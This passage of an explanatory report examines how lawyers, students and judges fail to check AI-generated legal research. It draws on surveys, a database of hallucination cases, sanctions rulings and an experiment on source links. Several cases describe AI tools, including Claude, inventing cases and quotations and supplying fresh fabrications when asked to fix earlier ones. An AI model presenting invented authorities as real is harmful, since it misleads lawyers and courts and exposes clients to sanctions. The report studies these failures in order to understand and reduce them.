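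Some students knew the risk but still didn't check AI output consistently. About 82% knew that submitting hallucinated cases to an Indian court can lead to penalties for contempt of court, but 53% said they checked AI output only "sometimes". If every student answered both questions, at least 130 of the 380 students were in both groups. About 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

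There is less evidence about judges. Williams cites a survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60% said they used at least one AI tool and 30% said they used AI for legal research. The question therefore matters for courts, but the survey does not show how often judges open the sources or catch a wrong answer. Williams also found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing.

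### What the court cases leave out

The largest collection of failures is a public database by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. Vaquill AI, a legal technology vendor, reports that it listed 2,184 cases on October 12, 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. In May the total was 1,455. (Williams gives a higher figure of over 2,293, and the reason for the difference isn't clear.)

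Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin says it doesn't cover all fake citations. It leaves out errors that lawyers caught before filing and errors that nobody noticed. Researchers would need to know about both to calculate how often checking works.

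AI use has also grown, so the growing count doesn't show that people have become worse at checking. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share containing text that software flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026, though such software makes mistakes.

The kinds of error in the database also depend on what courts can easily detect. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. A judge can establish that a case doesn't exist much faster than she can establish that a brief overstates a real case's holding, so the database probably undercounts misrepresented cases.

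Cheong and colleagues report that people representing themselves accounted for most of the cases as of April 2026 (803 of 1,345), while lawyers accounted for 509 and judges for 16.

Individual cases show more clearly how checking fails. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a dispute over legal fees, both sides filed briefs that cited nonexistent cases. According to the *Sanctions Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, one lawyer on each side had used AI and had not verified the authorities it produced. Each had a local co-counsel who signed the brief without reviewing it or knowing that AI had been used.

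Source links could not have helped the local lawyers, because they received an ordinary draft from a colleague, and any links or warnings in the AI tool would have been on someone else's screen. They relied on another lawyer to check the work, but that lawyer hadn't done so.

The written verification policy that Williams discusses belonged to one firm in the case. Kathleen Wilson, who drafted the plaintiff's brief, ran a separate firm that had no AI policy. The same failure occurred with and without a policy, but two firms are too few to tell whether policies help in general.

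Wilson told the court in January 2026 that she hadn't known AI could invent cases, but the judge didn't believe her. In March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy case that cited nonexistent cases and statutes, and she again admitted that she hadn't verified them. If students do check more after coming across fabricated citations, Wilson is an exception.

Steptoe reports that Judge Sharion Aycock disqualified all four lawyers in June and banned the two from other states from practicing in her district for two years. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* lists fines of $1,000 for each local lawyer, and of $2,500 and $3,500 for the two who had used AI.

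Another case, *Johnson v. Dunn*, provides a count of good citations, which the database can't. A partner at the law firm Butler Snow used ChatGPT to find citations and didn't verify them, although the firm's policy required written approval and independent verification. The firm then hired outside lawyers to review more than 2,400 citations in 330 of its other filings, according to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail*. They found no more that were hallucinated or mischaracterized. This suggests that the failure was unusual for the firm, but it isn't good evidence that the policy worked, because the number of those filings that involved AI is unknown.

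The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes the judge's account of *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers* (2026), a Louisiana case in which a lawyer named Wilkins used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write a brief. He had a law clerk review the draft, and the clerk found that some quotations were invented. Wilkins told Claude about the errors and asked it to correct them, but the revision contained new invented quotations, and he filed it without reviewing it. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the judge found seven quotations that either weren't in the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

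Wilkins had just seen proof that the tool invented quotations, and he still relied on it to replace them. The second version was new output that nobody had checked, though he may have thought of it as a corrected draft. He has since promised that "a human with a law degree" will check every citation and quotation before he files.

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) and *Flycatcher* made a similar mistake by turning to AI again when they needed an independent source. According to Charlotin's summary, the *Mata* lawyers responded to the court's questions about their citations by submitting copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The *Flycatcher* lawyer said he had put his brief through three rounds of AI review, and never personally checked the citations.

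When a lawyer doesn't check citations, someone else has to. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the judge in *Flycatcher* ordered the lawyer who had filed false citations to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the citations.

### Do the results apply to lawyers?

Kim and colleagues warn that their results may not generalize to people who know the subject. The participants had to answer unfamiliar questions without a search engine, and nothing serious depended on the result. Lawyers, by contrast, know how to read an opinion, can search a database independently, and can face sanctions for filing a false citation.

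Lawyers who work in their own field should therefore reject more wrong answers. But they also use research tools for questions outside their field, where they are more like the participants. A family lawyer, for example, might not notice that an answer about a bankruptcy filing deadline is wrong.

However, Kim and colleagues cite psychological research showing that superficial signs of quality influence people more when they have little time and little prior knowledge. Cheong and colleagues mention public defenders in Utah with as many as 525 misdemeanor cases each, and some in Louisiana with as many as 1,000 clients. A lawyer with that workload may know the law well but have only a few minutes for each answer.

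Checking a legal source also takes longer. The participants could often settle a question by finding one figure on a web page, and those who opened a link spent about one extra minute. A lawyer may need to read a whole opinion and then use a citator. If most people won't spend a minute checking a source, it would be unwise to assume that lawyers will always spend 15 minutes, even though they have a duty to check.

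The court cases show that liability doesn't make every lawyer careful, though it surely makes some more careful. All four lawyers in *Withers* acknowledged violating Rule 11.

The main effects probably run in the same direction for lawyers. Fluent explanations are likely to make them more accepting of answers, and links are likely to help those who read the sources. But the percentages shouldn't be applied to lawyers. To measure lawyers' own rates, researchers could give them a set of answers with known errors, as Kim and colleagues did, and record how many they reject and how long they take.

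### Designs that might improve checking

Showing source links is the best-supported change. If a tool were right 80% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, adding links to 100 answers shown on their own would lead people to reject two more wrong answers and accept five more right ones. They would take about 25 minutes longer in total, roughly a quarter more time.

People rejected more wrong answers when they saw links alone than when they saw links with an explanation, and they took slightly less time. But they preferred responses with explanations. Lawyers would probably find a research tool without explanations frustrating, because a legal answer usually needs some reasoning, and an answer of just "not jurisdictional" isn't much use in a memo.

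Kim and colleagues suggest two compromises, neither of which they tested. A tool could place the sources above the explanation or highlight them, so that people notice them first. It could also detect and highlight contradictions in its own answer, but this might make people less alert to errors that the tool misses.

The claim-by-claim audit record in *GANDR* could also direct a lawyer to the right sentence, but *GANDR* didn't test whether people who saw the labels caught more errors or spent less time. Since the "supported" label was sometimes wrong, it could lead people to accept bad claims they would otherwise have checked.
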